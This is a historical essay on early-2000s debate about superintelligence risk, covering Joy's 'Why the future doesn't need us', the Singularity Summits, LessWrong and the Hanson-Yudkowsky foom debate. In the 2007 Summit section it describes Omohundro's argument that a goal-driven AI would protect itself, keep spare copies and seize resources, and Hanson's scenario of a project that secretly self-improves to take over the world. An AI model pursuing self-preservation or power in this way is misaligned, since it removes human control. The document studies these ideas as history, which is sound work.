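Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, because he had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, co-founded Sun and helped to create the programming language Java. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his fears to the autumn of 1998, when he and Kurzweil both spoke at a technology conference. Joy was sitting with Searle in the hotel bar when Kurzweil joined them and resumed an argument from a panel that Joy had missed. Kurzweil thought people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle answered that this was impossible because robots could not be conscious. Joy had heard such talk before and considered it science fiction, but now an inventor he respected was forecasting it for the near future.

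Kurzweil gave Joy part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most describes two ways intelligent machines could end human freedom. People might hand over more and more decisions because the machines made them better, until society became so complex that switching the machines off would be suicide. Or a small elite might keep control of the machines and no longer need everyone else. Joy did not learn until he turned the page that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with bombs in a campaign against industrial society. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

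Joy began showing friends the passage, along with extracts from Moravec's new book, *Robot*. Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. Joy flew to Los Angeles to ask Danny Hillis what he thought, and Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

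### Self-replication and relinquishment

Joy's main argument covered three technologies: genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. It can be set out as follows:

1. A bomb explodes once, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". The same is true of an engineered germ or a nanobot.
2. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities. The new technologies would require mainly knowledge, so small groups or even individuals could use them to kill on a huge scale.
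3. Companies are developing them for profit, which makes them harder to watch than weapons in government laboratories.
4. Defences would fail or be dangerous themselves. For example, a shield of nanobots that protected the living world might attack it by mistake.
5. The only realistic alternative is relinquishment, which means giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

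Joy's model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, which led to an international ban in 1972. He proposed inspections, an oath for scientists like the one doctors take, and protection of trade secrets so that companies would open their laboratories. He conceded that inspecting a whole commercial industry would be much harder than inspecting weapons programmes.

Joy's example of biological weapons is weaker than he made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then ran an enormous secret germ-weapons programme for years. And the United States had given up weapons it thought it did not need, whereas genetic engineering and AI were expected to bring cures and profits. But Joy was right that states sometimes abandon a technology voluntarily, and Vinge did not allow for this when he claimed that competition makes the Singularity inevitable.

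### How much of Joy's article concerned superintelligence

Joy wrote little about superintelligence in his Wired article. He never mentioned Vinge or the Singularity in the main text, and the word "superintelligent" appears only in a phrase quoted from Moravec about a human who turns into an "unbounded superintelligent robot". Joy thought computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000 would make intelligent robots possible by 2030, and that a robot species would soon follow. He was uncomfortable that he might be helping to create "the technology that may replace our species". But he saw the robots as dangerous because they could reproduce and compete, as germs and nanobots could, and he did not discuss an intelligence explosion.

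Joy's readers learned that machines might displace humans, and that a leading engineer thought this could happen within their lifetimes. Joy did not explain why a superintelligence might pursue a goal its makers never intended, as Bostrom would with paperclips three years later. He also did not suggest that researchers might find a way to make such a machine safe. The passage from Kaczynski came closest to later worries about AI, because it described people losing control through a series of convenient decisions, without any revolt by the machines.

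Joy also reported that John Leslie put the chance of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and that Kurzweil believed humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through". Both estimates covered all dangers combined, but Kurzweil's was still surprisingly pessimistic for the best-known optimist in the field. Joy was more worried than Kurzweil partly because he had spent his career trying to make software reliable and knew how often it failed.

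### The reaction to Joy

*Wired* sold several hundred thousand copies a month, and newspapers spread Joy's warning further. The *Washington Post* report that SL4 members shared that March was about his article. Seven months later, Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, was still explaining the controversy to readers of a local paper in Princeton, New Jersey, under a headline about whether the future would be *Star Trek* or *Terminator*. People were interested mostly because of who Joy was. Others had made the same points for years, and some of his acquaintances told him his worries were old hat.

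On 1 April 2000 Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, held a symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. He wanted experts to examine claims that most of them ignored. Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy all spoke, as did the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly, the astronomer Frank Drake, and John Holland and John Koza, who had pioneered programs that evolve. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent remarks, Kurzweil recalls that Stanford organised a conference in 2000 in response to his forecast of human-level AI by 2029. He probably means this symposium. Hofstadter remained torn, and in a 2007 interview he compared Kurzweil's and Moravec's ideas to good food blended with dog excrement, so that nobody could tell which was which.

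Brown and Duguid, who studied how people use technology, thought Joy and Kurzweil had both looked at the technology alone and forgotten that societies respond to it. They saw the same mistake in the 1950s, when futurists predicted a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Neither came about. This is a fair criticism of anyone who projects a trend fifty years ahead. It is less reassuring about danger, since people avoided nuclear war partly because many of them took the pessimists seriously.

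Jaron Lanier attacked the forecast itself in "One Half of a Manifesto", which appeared in 2000 on Edge, a website for essays by scientists, and then in *Wired*. He used the term "cybernetic totalism" for the belief that people are essentially information and that faster computers will soon produce minds superior to theirs. Lanier wrote that hardware improved exponentially, but large programs remained as brittle as ever, and engineers used the extra power to write bigger ones. He was more afraid that people would adapt themselves to stupid machines because they believed the machines were intelligent. Joy and Lanier drew opposite conclusions from the same experience of bad software. Lanier did not allow for programs that learn their abilities from data, which have since improved rapidly with more computing power.

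Kurzweil and Joy appeared together so often that organisers treated them as the designated optimist and pessimist. Kurzweil wrote that he usually defended Joy, because other panellists thought the technologies were too far off to matter. When a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanobots were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress, but he expected progress to accelerate and deliver them in 25.

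Kurzweil disagreed with Joy about what to do. He argued that giving up whole fields would deny treatment to sick people and drive research underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. He preferred "fine grained" relinquishment, which meant giving up only particular designs. Engineers could agree not to build anything that copies itself in the wild, or could make each nanobot get its copying instructions from a central computer. He took some comfort from the fact that people had kept computer viruses under control without giving up computers.

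The comparison with computer viruses is of limited use for the worst cases. Viruses do a lot of damage before anyone finds a cure, and Bostrom argued that with existential risks nobody could learn from the first failure. Kurzweil replied that people would take far greater care with something lethal. But all his proposals concerned things that copy themselves, and none would stop a single superintelligent machine that persuaded people to serve its goals.

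The Extropians treated Joy mainly as an opponent. Max More answered him in an essay called "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future", and in 2001 the Extropy Institute launched the Progress Action Coalition, or Pro-Act, to bring together groups that would defend new technology against people who wanted to restrict it. The coalition had little visible effect. Its launch was part of the same campaign as the institute's June conference, which included a panel on friendly superintelligence. At the conference, Extropians could hear about the danger of superintelligence from people who wanted to build it, but many were unlikely to accept that warning from someone who wanted to stop its development.

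### How Kurzweil changed the meaning of "Singularity"

Joy did not use the word, so most general readers who came across "the Singularity" in these years found it used in Kurzweil's sense. *What is the Singularity?* (Vinge 1993), a copy of Vinge's essay on one of Kurzweil's websites, called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity". Kurzweil instead defined it as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that human life is irreversibly transformed. This is closer to what von Neumann and Ulam had meant. Superhuman intelligence was still a large part of it, but so were cures for ageing, virtual reality and nanobots in the blood.

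Kurzweil also dropped most of Vinge's claim that nobody could see past the Singularity. He compared it to a black hole, as Vinge had, but pointed out that physicists can work out a good deal about black holes without visiting one. He then described life after the Singularity in detail, including a redesigned digestive system. He also broadened the term "Singularitarian". Yudkowsky had reserved it for people who worked to bring the Singularity about, while Kurzweil applied it to anyone who understood the idea and had thought about what it meant for their own life.

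By the time of Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the meaning of the term had moved far from Vinge's. According to the publisher's description, AI will exceed human intelligence by 2030 and become superintelligent during the 2030s, but the Singularity will come only by 2045, when people can connect their brains directly to AI. In Vinge's sense, the Singularity would already have happened about ten years earlier.

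Vinge's definition raises the question of what superhuman minds would do with people. In Kurzweil's version the question hardly arises, because people become the superhuman minds. Someone could therefore read his books, believe in the Singularity and expect to live a very long time, without seeing any danger in it. A sceptic who thought the nanobots and the immortality were fantasy could also dismiss superintelligence risk along with them, although Good, Vinge and Bostrom had argued for it without relying on either.

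## The Singularity Summits and the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, 2006 to 2009

Kurzweil had far more readers than the Singularity Institute, and in 2006 the institute began trying to reach them. It helped organize a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, with Kurzweil as the main attraction. Late that year Yudkowsky began writing for the blog Overcoming Bias, where he set out to teach people to reason well before he asked them to worry about AI. Both efforts departed from his 2000 plan, which had left the general public until last.

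### Peter Thiel and the Stanford Summit

Peter Thiel had co-founded PayPal, which eBay bought for $1.5 billion in 2002, and then started a hedge fund in San Francisco. For his first gift to the institute, he matched other people's donations up to $100,000 between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006. They gave the full amount, so the drive raised $200,000. By comparison, the institute had taken in about $9,000 over two months in the spring of 2004. Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011) says the money was for more full-time staff, another research fellow and a conference at Stanford.

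Tyler Emerson, the institute's director, wrote that Thiel became interested because the institute's aims, and especially Yudkowsky's work, had impressed him. Emerson's email appears in *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension website Fight Aging!. As director he had a stake in this account, but he was correcting a post that had credited him with recruiting Thiel. He also insisted that the conference was Stanford's event, organised by its Symbolic Systems Program, and that the institute was only a co-sponsor. Two years later the institute named Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel as the conference's founders.

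Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, forwarded the summit's press release to the Extropians' list. The release defined the Singularity first as the creation of superintelligence and then in Kurzweil's broader sense, and it listed a question for most of the speakers. Kurzweil would consider how humans could stay in control, and Bostrom whether superintelligence would reduce other existential risks. Hofstadter, who had held the "spiritual robots" symposium in 2000, would ask how likely it was that "superminds" would eclipse people within a few decades. The environmental writer Bill McKibben, who opposed the pursuit of immortality, would appear from Maine on a life-size 3D display.

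The Summit took place on 13 May 2006 in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium, and admission was free. Wikipedia puts the attendance at 1,300. The event's publicist claimed more than 1,800 filled seats and another 1,000 people on the waiting list, according to Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*. The publicist had a reason to choose the highest number available, but even 1,300 is more than twice the readership of the Extropians' list in 1995.

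Not everyone in the audience believed in the Singularity. One account in the roundup complained that the speakers with the "most reactionary views" got the most applause. Bloggers covered the event as it happened. Most newspapers were slower, though the *San Francisco Chronicle* had published an article the day before. In its opening, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced, Yudkowsky said that superintelligence could be "very, very good" if people got it right and "very, very bad" if they got it wrong.

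Thiel kept giving to the institute. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* reported that he was funding a new $400,000 matching challenge and that Kurzweil had joined the board. The institute raised over $500,000 in 2007, ten times as much as the World Transhumanist Association, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2008). Its management did not keep up with its income, and in 2009 two former employees stole $118,803, more than Thiel's first gift.

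### San Francisco, 2007

The second Summit took place on 8 and 9 September 2007 at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. Abate (2007) wrote in the *Chronicle* article *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence* that more than 700 people were expected. Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, written for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, that about 600 attended. Thiel told Abate that AI's promoters had oversold it for so long that people now underestimated it.

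Yudkowsky opened by dividing believers in the Singularity into three schools, which roughly match the three meanings of the word. He called them "Event Horizon", after Vinge's limit on prediction, "Accelerationist", for Kurzweil and his followers, and "Intelligence Explosion", after Good. He told the audience that the schools "support each other", which was tactful at a conference built around Kurzweil. But Accelerationists who describe life in the 2040s in detail are making predictions that the Event Horizon school considers impossible.

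Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that progress in general was accelerating. World output had grown by a fairly steady 1.6 percent a year for a century, and life expectancy had risen steadily too. Kurzweil, speaking by video link, answered that his claim was mainly about information technology, and that output figures don't measure improvements in quality. A new iMac cost about half as much as an Apple II had in 1977, even before adjusting for inflation, and could do far more. This argument is a good defence of his graphs of computing power, but a weaker one of his larger claim that all technical progress speeds up.

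The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the talk that mattered most for the argument about danger. His reasoning was roughly as follows:

1. A rational machine takes whatever actions best serve its goal.
2. A better design would serve the goal better, so the machine will want to improve itself.
3. It can't serve the goal if someone destroys it, so it will protect itself, for example by keeping spare copies.
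4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, matter and computing power, so it will try to acquire them.
5. People need the same resources, so it may come into conflict with them even if its goal has nothing to do with them.

Bostrom's paperclip example had shown how one strange goal could lead to disaster. Omohundro argued that very different goals, including sensible ones, would lead to the same dangerous behaviour. The text of his talk, published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), quotes Good's famous paragraph but leaves out the condition that the machine be docile. He still concluded that people needed to think very carefully. His argument is open to the same objection as the paperclip example, that a machine with several aims or limited ones may not behave this way.

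Omohundro proposed teaching machines the highest human values, such as love and compassion. Yudkowsky saw a problem with fixing any generation's values in a machine. If the ancient Greeks had done so, he suggested, their AIs would have vetoed a civilisation that abolished slavery and gave women rights. J. Storrs Hall, who worked on molecular manufacturing, wanted machines to have something like a conscience and source code that was open to inspection. Hughes proposed that only governments should own dangerous AIs, as with nuclear weapons. Bailey replied that governments could behave like psychopaths too. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, was much more optimistic and thought such machines would quite likely arrive in less than five years.

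The Associated Press covered the meeting in *Techies Ponder Computers Smarter Than Us* (2007), which included a warning from AI researchers that it was time to develop ethical guidelines. A blogger reposted the story on Rants from the Rookery as *I think I saw this movie* (2007) and added a joke about having to squash one of the machines in a press, apparently an allusion to *The Terminator*. On Slashdot, runamock's post *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit* drew 543 comments, more than three times as many as the 2001 post about Vinge. Comments are a rough measure of interest, but many programmers evidently had an opinion on the subject by this time.

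### San Jose and New York

In his Overcoming Bias post *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), Yudkowsky announced the next meeting and conceded that the earlier Summits had been media successes but not fundraising successes. A comment on the post said that the Stanford event had cost $110,000, all paid by the institute and sponsors, and that tickets in 2007 had brought in only $50,000. The institute therefore charged more for the 2008 Summit and sold fewer seats. It was held on 25 October at the Montgomery Theater in San Jose, and all 500 places sold, according to The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008).

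Of the speakers, Justin Rattner, the chief technology officer of Intel, did the most for the institute's reputation, because he was a senior engineer at the world's largest chip maker and took the Singularity seriously. Vinge talked on stage with a reporter from the financial channel CNBC. One audience member, dw2, came away convinced that nobody could keep dismissing the idea as irrelevant. In *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008), he imagined company planners rejecting any forecast that left it out, but added that whether the Singularity would happen was a different question.

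In 2009 the Summit moved to the 92nd Street Y in New York, on 3 and 4 October. *Machine Intelligence* (Myers 2009), an article for *Forbes*, reported that more than 800 people came and that a weekend ticket cost $498. Speakers included the philosopher David Chalmers, the mathematician Stephen Wolfram, Hanson and Thiel. Two hedge-fund managers had flown in from London because they considered the Singularity vital to long-term investment. Michael Vassar, the institute's new president, told Myers that people in a post-Singularity world would be "as powerless as jellyfish" are today. The crowd's favourite talk, though, was about driverless cars. Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who hadn't attended, told Myers that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity.

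*Popular Science* also covered the New York meeting, and The New Atlantis (2009), a journal critical of transhumanism, reported on it live. In three years, coverage of the conference had moved from bloggers and a local newspaper to the national business and science press.

### How much of the programme was about danger

The institute, now called MIRI, keeps the programmes in its *Singularity Summit*, and a volunteers' index, the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, covers the same years. The table counts talks whose titles refer to danger, or to making machines and their makers safe or good. It excludes introductions, panels and follow-ups.

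| Summit | Place | Attendance | Talks on danger or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | Stanford | 1,300 to 1,800 | 4 of 11 |
| September 2007 | San Francisco | about 600 | 5 of 19 |
| October 2008 | San Jose | 500 | 0 of 15 |
| October 2009 | New York | more than 800 | 3 of 27 |

That is 12 of the 72 talks, or one in six. Counting by title can miss relevant talks, such as Omohundro's "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence". The share rises to nearly a quarter if the count also includes his talk, Hughes's 2007 talk, and the 2006 talks by Kurzweil, Hofstadter and Yudkowsky, whose announced questions were about human control, displacement or benefit. The 2008 Summit had "Risk" in its official subtitle, but the talk whose title came closest to that subject was about robots and unemployment. Advance publicity listed Yudkowsky as a speaker that year, but neither programme includes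 a talk by him.

This is probably because well-known speakers drew the audience and the press, and most of them came to talk about their own work on brains, robots or ageing. Someone who attended a Summit would have learned that serious people expected machines to overtake humans, but might not have learned why this could be fatal, depending on the year and the talks they attended.

### Overcoming Bias

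Robin Hanson started the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and its first post apparently appeared on the 20th. The blog was about why people believe false things and how they might do better. *Timeline of the rationality community*, on the Timelines site, lists 21 contributors from an early version of the blog. Several had known each other from the Extropians' circle, including Hanson, Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky, Finney, McCluskey and Hibbert. Others were academics with no obvious connection to that circle, such as the economist Justin Wolfers and the philosopher Michael Huemer. Readers who came for arguments about medicine or elections could regularly encounter people who thought about superintelligence.

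Yudkowsky posted almost every day, and by April 2009 he had finished several hundred essays, which readers came to call the Sequences. They covered probability, common errors of judgment, the misuse of words, quantum mechanics, the nature of morality and, fairly late in the series, AI. Unlike SL4, the essays began with the basics, so readers needed patience but no background knowledge.

He had several reasons for this order. One was recruitment, since the essays largely replaced the book he had hoped in 2003 would attract programmers. He also agreed with Bostrom that trial and error would not work here, so ordinary mistakes in reasoning could threaten human survival. And he believed, as he had written in his chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, that such mistakes kept people from taking the danger seriously. His 2009 talk in New York was called "Cognitive biases and giant risks".

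One weakness of this method was that people who had read hundreds of Yudkowsky's persuasive essays were inclined to trust him on the next subject, and might mistake that trust for a conclusion they had reached independently. The institute was also open about using the blogs to find staff and supporters. But the essays also taught readers ways of reasoning that they could use to criticize Yudkowsky's own arguments. His most persistent critic was Robin Hanson, who had founded Overcoming Bias.

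### The debate of late 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about runaway machine intelligence since 1998. From November 2008 they debated it in a long series of posts, which MIRI later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" was their word for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities, which Vinge had called a hard takeoff. Both men expected machine intelligence to transform the world, and Hanson thought that computer copies of human brains might make the economy grow enormously faster. But they disagreed about whether one small project, or one machine, could get so far ahead that it controlled everyone else.

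Hanson began on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks an investor for money. It has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in secret until its costs are so low that it can emerge suddenly and "take over the world". Hanson wrote that sets of tools do sometimes improve each other quickly, but that such "storms" usually run out, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what would persuade the investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

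The next day Hanson offered Douglas Engelbart as a real case. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a team that worked on this. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson thought Engelbart should have had a decent chance of overtaking the world if a head start in self-improving tools were enough. He argued that a few key insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

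Hanson then listed conditions that would make the winner of a technological race more or less dominant. A winner gains more if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if each victory makes the next one easier. It gains less if rivals can copy its methods or if it has to buy what it needs from others. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every competitor, but farmers and factory owners had a much smaller advantage over their rivals. Hanson attributed the smaller advantage mainly to information leaking more easily, and thought it was a good sign for the future.

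Yudkowsky accepted the listed conditions but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor can use what it produces to improve itself further. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the planet and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools made his engineers somewhat more productive but left their brains the same, whereas an AI that rewrote its own program would be changing the thing that did the inventing. This is the best reply to the Engelbart example because it identifies a specific difference between the cases.

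The larger argument that Yudkowsky built on this can be set out in four steps:

1. Human brains are a few times larger than chimpanzees' and quite similar in design, but humans can do vastly more. Modest changes to a mind can therefore have very large effects.
2. Evolution produced those changes by a slow method that stayed much the same throughout.
3. An AI that improves itself also improves its method of improvement, so each gain can help to produce the next.
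4. Such a loop will probably either die out or run away. For progress to continue at a pace people could follow, the difficulty of each new step would have to rise at just the right rate, which would be a coincidence.

Hanson's strongest reply was that Yudkowsky relied on his own abstractions, such as "recursion", which nobody had tested on more familiar cases. Economists, by contrast, had checked their ideas about growth and innovation against a great deal of history. Hanson also thought an intelligent machine would need an enormous stock of detailed knowledge as well as a clever design. He admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to write down common-sense knowledge piece by piece, whereas Yudkowsky's early model had been Lenat's self-improving program Eurisko. If knowledge matters most, projects will gain by trading and copying, and none is likely to get far ahead alone.

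Neither argument is conclusive. Hanson's history contains no case of a mind that could redesign itself, and a single chimpanzee-to-human transition isn't enough evidence to predict the returns to further improvement. The comparison with chimpanzees could also support Hanson's emphasis on sharing, since much of what humans can do comes from language and from ideas they learn from each other.

The debate on Overcoming Bias did not bring Hanson and Yudkowsky much closer. In an early comment, Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was using "friendly" to mean a competitor that did not dominate others, while Yudkowsky used it to mean a machine with good goals, however powerful. He questioned whether Hanson knew his position at all. Hanson apologised and reworded the post. They debated again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street.

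The exchange was still valuable to the blog's readers because it put the best available objection next to the argument, and Hanson knew the subject and was not shocked by predictions about the future. It also showed that superintelligence risk depended on separate questions about speed, how far one project could get ahead, and the machine's goals. Such criticism was rare. In 2012 Yudkowsky called a new critique by the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky only the second attempt at informed criticism of the institute, after Hanson's. He did not count Hibbard's 2003 paper, but his remark suggests how few outsiders had engaged with the argument in twelve years.

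### LessWrong

Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, which opened for testing in late February 2009 and began letting members publish posts on 5 March. Readers could vote posts and comments up or down, and replies appeared in threads. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

LessWrong began with a temporary ban on discussing the institute and Friendly AI, so that it would not become just another forum about the Singularity. Timelines quotes the institute's review of 2009, which called the site "a key venue" for recruitment. Many participants in the institute's new visiting fellows programme had first heard of the institute on LessWrong.

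LessWrong's membership was small at first. The blogger Scott Alexander ran the site's first survey in the spring of 2009, and 166 people answered. All but a handful were men, and the average age was about 27. The respondents were volunteers, and many more people must have read the site without taking part, so the survey can't measure its audience. But it suggests that the active members resembled the young men who had dominated the Extropians' polls in 2002. The 2011 survey had more than a thousand respondents.

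### Skype, DeepMind and Singularity University

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the internet telephone company Skype, came into contact with the institute in these years and later became a major donor. In the winter of 2010 to 2011, he and Edwin Evans, who had been the institute's most generous donor in the spring of 2004, offered to match gifts of up to $125,000.

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke at the San Francisco Summit in August 2010, the year they founded the AI company DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. They also wanted to meet Thiel. *Genius Makers* (2021), Cade Metz's history of AI, describes how they got into a party at Thiel's house, where Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, caught his attention by talking about chess instead of asking for money. Thiel, a rated chess master, invited them back to present their plans, and his venture fund became one of DeepMind's first backers.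 The institute that held the Summit feared careless work on general AI, but its conference had helped to launch a company whose purpose was to build it, although the founders might have found the money elsewhere. Because Legg took the danger seriously, the contact also brought the institute's concerns into a leading laboratory from the beginning.

Meanwhile, Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize Foundation and a speaker at the 2008 Summit, set up Singularity University, which began teaching in 2009 at a NASA research centre in California. A press release from the Singularity Institute (2009) described it as backed by Google and NASA. It gave no degrees, but ran short programmes for entrepreneurs and executives on how fast-improving technologies, from genetics to robotics, could solve large problems and create businesses. "Singularity" in its name referred to acceleration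 and opportunity, and students did not have to believe that machines would ever surpass humans.

In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Summit. Joshua Fox, who followed the institute's work, welcomed the sale because he considered the conference "always off-topic" for the institute. The following month the institute dropped "Singularity" from its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

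## How AI researchers and the technical press responded in 2008 and 2009

By 2008 Kurzweil's books and the Summits had made the Singularity prominent enough for two professional bodies to respond. In June *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the engineers' association IEEE, published a special report on the Singularity. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI research. The same year he asked a panel of colleagues to consider the long-term effects of AI, including whether people might lose control of it.

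### The special issue of *IEEE Spectrum*

In his introduction, IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette complained of "essentially credulous" articles in the science press. He thought that many believers mainly wanted to escape death, and noted that they tended to predict the necessary breakthroughs within their own lifetimes. But he accepted that the brain was a kind of computer and that someone would eventually build a conscious machine. Other magazines were more receptive, and Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008) included a forecast that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

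Zorpette had looked for contributors who, with a few exceptions, had not publicly accepted or rejected the idea. Several of them thought machines would one day match people, but only Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence would probably arrive by 2030. Hanson described an economy that machines had made almost unrecognisable. Most of the others attacked some part of the forecast. The Slashdot user jbcarr83 (2008), in *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity*, told other readers that most of the articles expected a Singularity, which is true only in a loose sense.

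The science writer John Horgan attacked the claims about brains. In Andy Ross's online abridgement, *IEEE Special Report*, Horgan estimated the brain's computing power at 10^16 operations a second by the usual method of counting connections. He expected supercomputers to pass that figure within a decade, but pointed out that neuroscientists did not know how the brain encodes information. Some suspected that the exact timing of signals matters as well as their number. The neurobiologist Steven Rose thought that genes and hormones also take part in the brain's computation, so its true power might be many orders of magnitude greater. These objections, like David Linden's to Kurzweil, apply mainly to the idea of copying a brain.

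Nordmann (2008), a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, denied in *Singular Simplicity* that technical progress was speeding up. Born in 1956, he compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power arrive, and child mortality in industrialised countries fall by 80 percent. He thought only computing and the contraceptive pill had changed his own world as deeply.

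Nordmann also objected to how enthusiasts extrapolated trends. Between 2002 and 2006, the speed at which people could send signals from the brain to a computer rose from 2 bits a minute to 40, and some people inferred that it would match speech by 2020. But the user had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and nobody could learn how to remove that obstacle by extrapolating the trend. Moore's law had held partly because chip makers adopted it as a target and spent vast sums to meet it. Nobody had reason to assume that medicine or brain research would follow a similar law.

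These arguments weaken Kurzweil's case more than Good's, because a machine that could redesign itself might improve quickly even if technology in general had been slowing down for a century. A reader called TomC argued similarly in a comment under the article, writing that past acceleration was only supporting evidence and that the real question was whether anyone could produce a self-improving AI.

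Jeff Hawkins, who had founded Palm Computing and was by then developing software modelled on the brain's cortex, came closest to answering Good directly. He argued that intelligence depends largely on experience and training, so a machine that designed a better machine would still have to train it. He added that exponential growth uses up exponentially more matter, energy and time, all of which are limited. Hawkins was probably right that training is a bottleneck. But he expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly, so his argument rules out a runaway increase in intelligence but not superintelligence.

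### Brooks and Vinge on what would happen to people

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was the best-known AI researcher among the contributors. In *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, Brooks (2008) accepted that people are machines and that engineers could in principle build machines equal to them. He expected machines to improve over a long period, generation by generation, under ordinary economic pressures, rather than in a sudden "big bang". He listed four abilities that a general AI would need: a two-year-old's recognition of objects, a four-year-old's language, a six-year-old's dexterity and an eight-year-old's understanding of other people. He thought it might take ten years or a hundred for machines to acquire them.

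Brooks did not think machines would take over, because he expected people to put the same technology into their own heads and bodies and so always stay a step ahead. His argument has the same weakness as Kurzweil's optimism, since it holds only if implants improve at least as fast as external machines. Machines have since far surpassed the language ability of a four-year-old, but very few people have computers in their brains.

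Vinge closed the issue. He stood by his 1993 forecast, barring a catastrophe, and added a fifth route, "Digital Gaia", to his original four. In it, linked microprocessors embedded in everyday objects become a superhuman mind, so that "reality itself would wake up." He borrowed Hanson's image of the tasks that only humans can do as dry land and the tasks that machines can do as a rising sea. The land had once been a continent but was an archipelago by the end of the 1900s, and Vinge asked whether any island was safe.

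He also gave a new reason for expecting a hard takeoff. In a passage that the technology site Gizmodo quoted, he described researchers whose experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. He based this partly on his old analogy with the rise of humans and partly on Slammer, a computer worm that spread across the internet within minutes in 2003. But Slammer was a finished program copying itself, so its speed doesn't show that a program could become more intelligent that quickly.

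The magazine also asked well-known figures for short opinions. Of the ten whose answers Ross reproduces, the systems researcher John Casti, the computer designer Gordon Bell and the social entrepreneur Jim Fruchterman broadly accepted the idea. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason to believe in it, and Hofstadter doubted that it would happen in the next couple of centuries. Gordon Moore, whose law many of the forecasts relied on, was also sceptical. He admitted he didn't know why he felt that way, but suggested machines would struggle to match human hands.

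### The AAAI panel

According to the note on Vinge in the *Spectrum* issue, he first used the term "Singularity" in 1982, on a panel at the AAAI's annual conference. In 2008, Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, recruited 23 other researchers, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. None of the people who had developed the case for superintelligence risk, such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro, was among them.

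The terms of reference, still on AAAI's website, cite Good on the intelligence explosion and Vinge on the Singularity. The panel's task was to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences" and to separate myths from realities. Members split into three groups, led by David McAllester (control and the pace of progress), Milind Tambe (disruptive advances) and David Waltz (ethics and law).

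After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 of the 25 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that they chose the site partly for this symbolism, but that the two situations were very different. The biologists had met during a moratorium on fast-moving research, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

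Horvitz and Selman published their interim report in August, recording "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. McAllester's group suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely, and turning attention to problems researchers could act on sooner.

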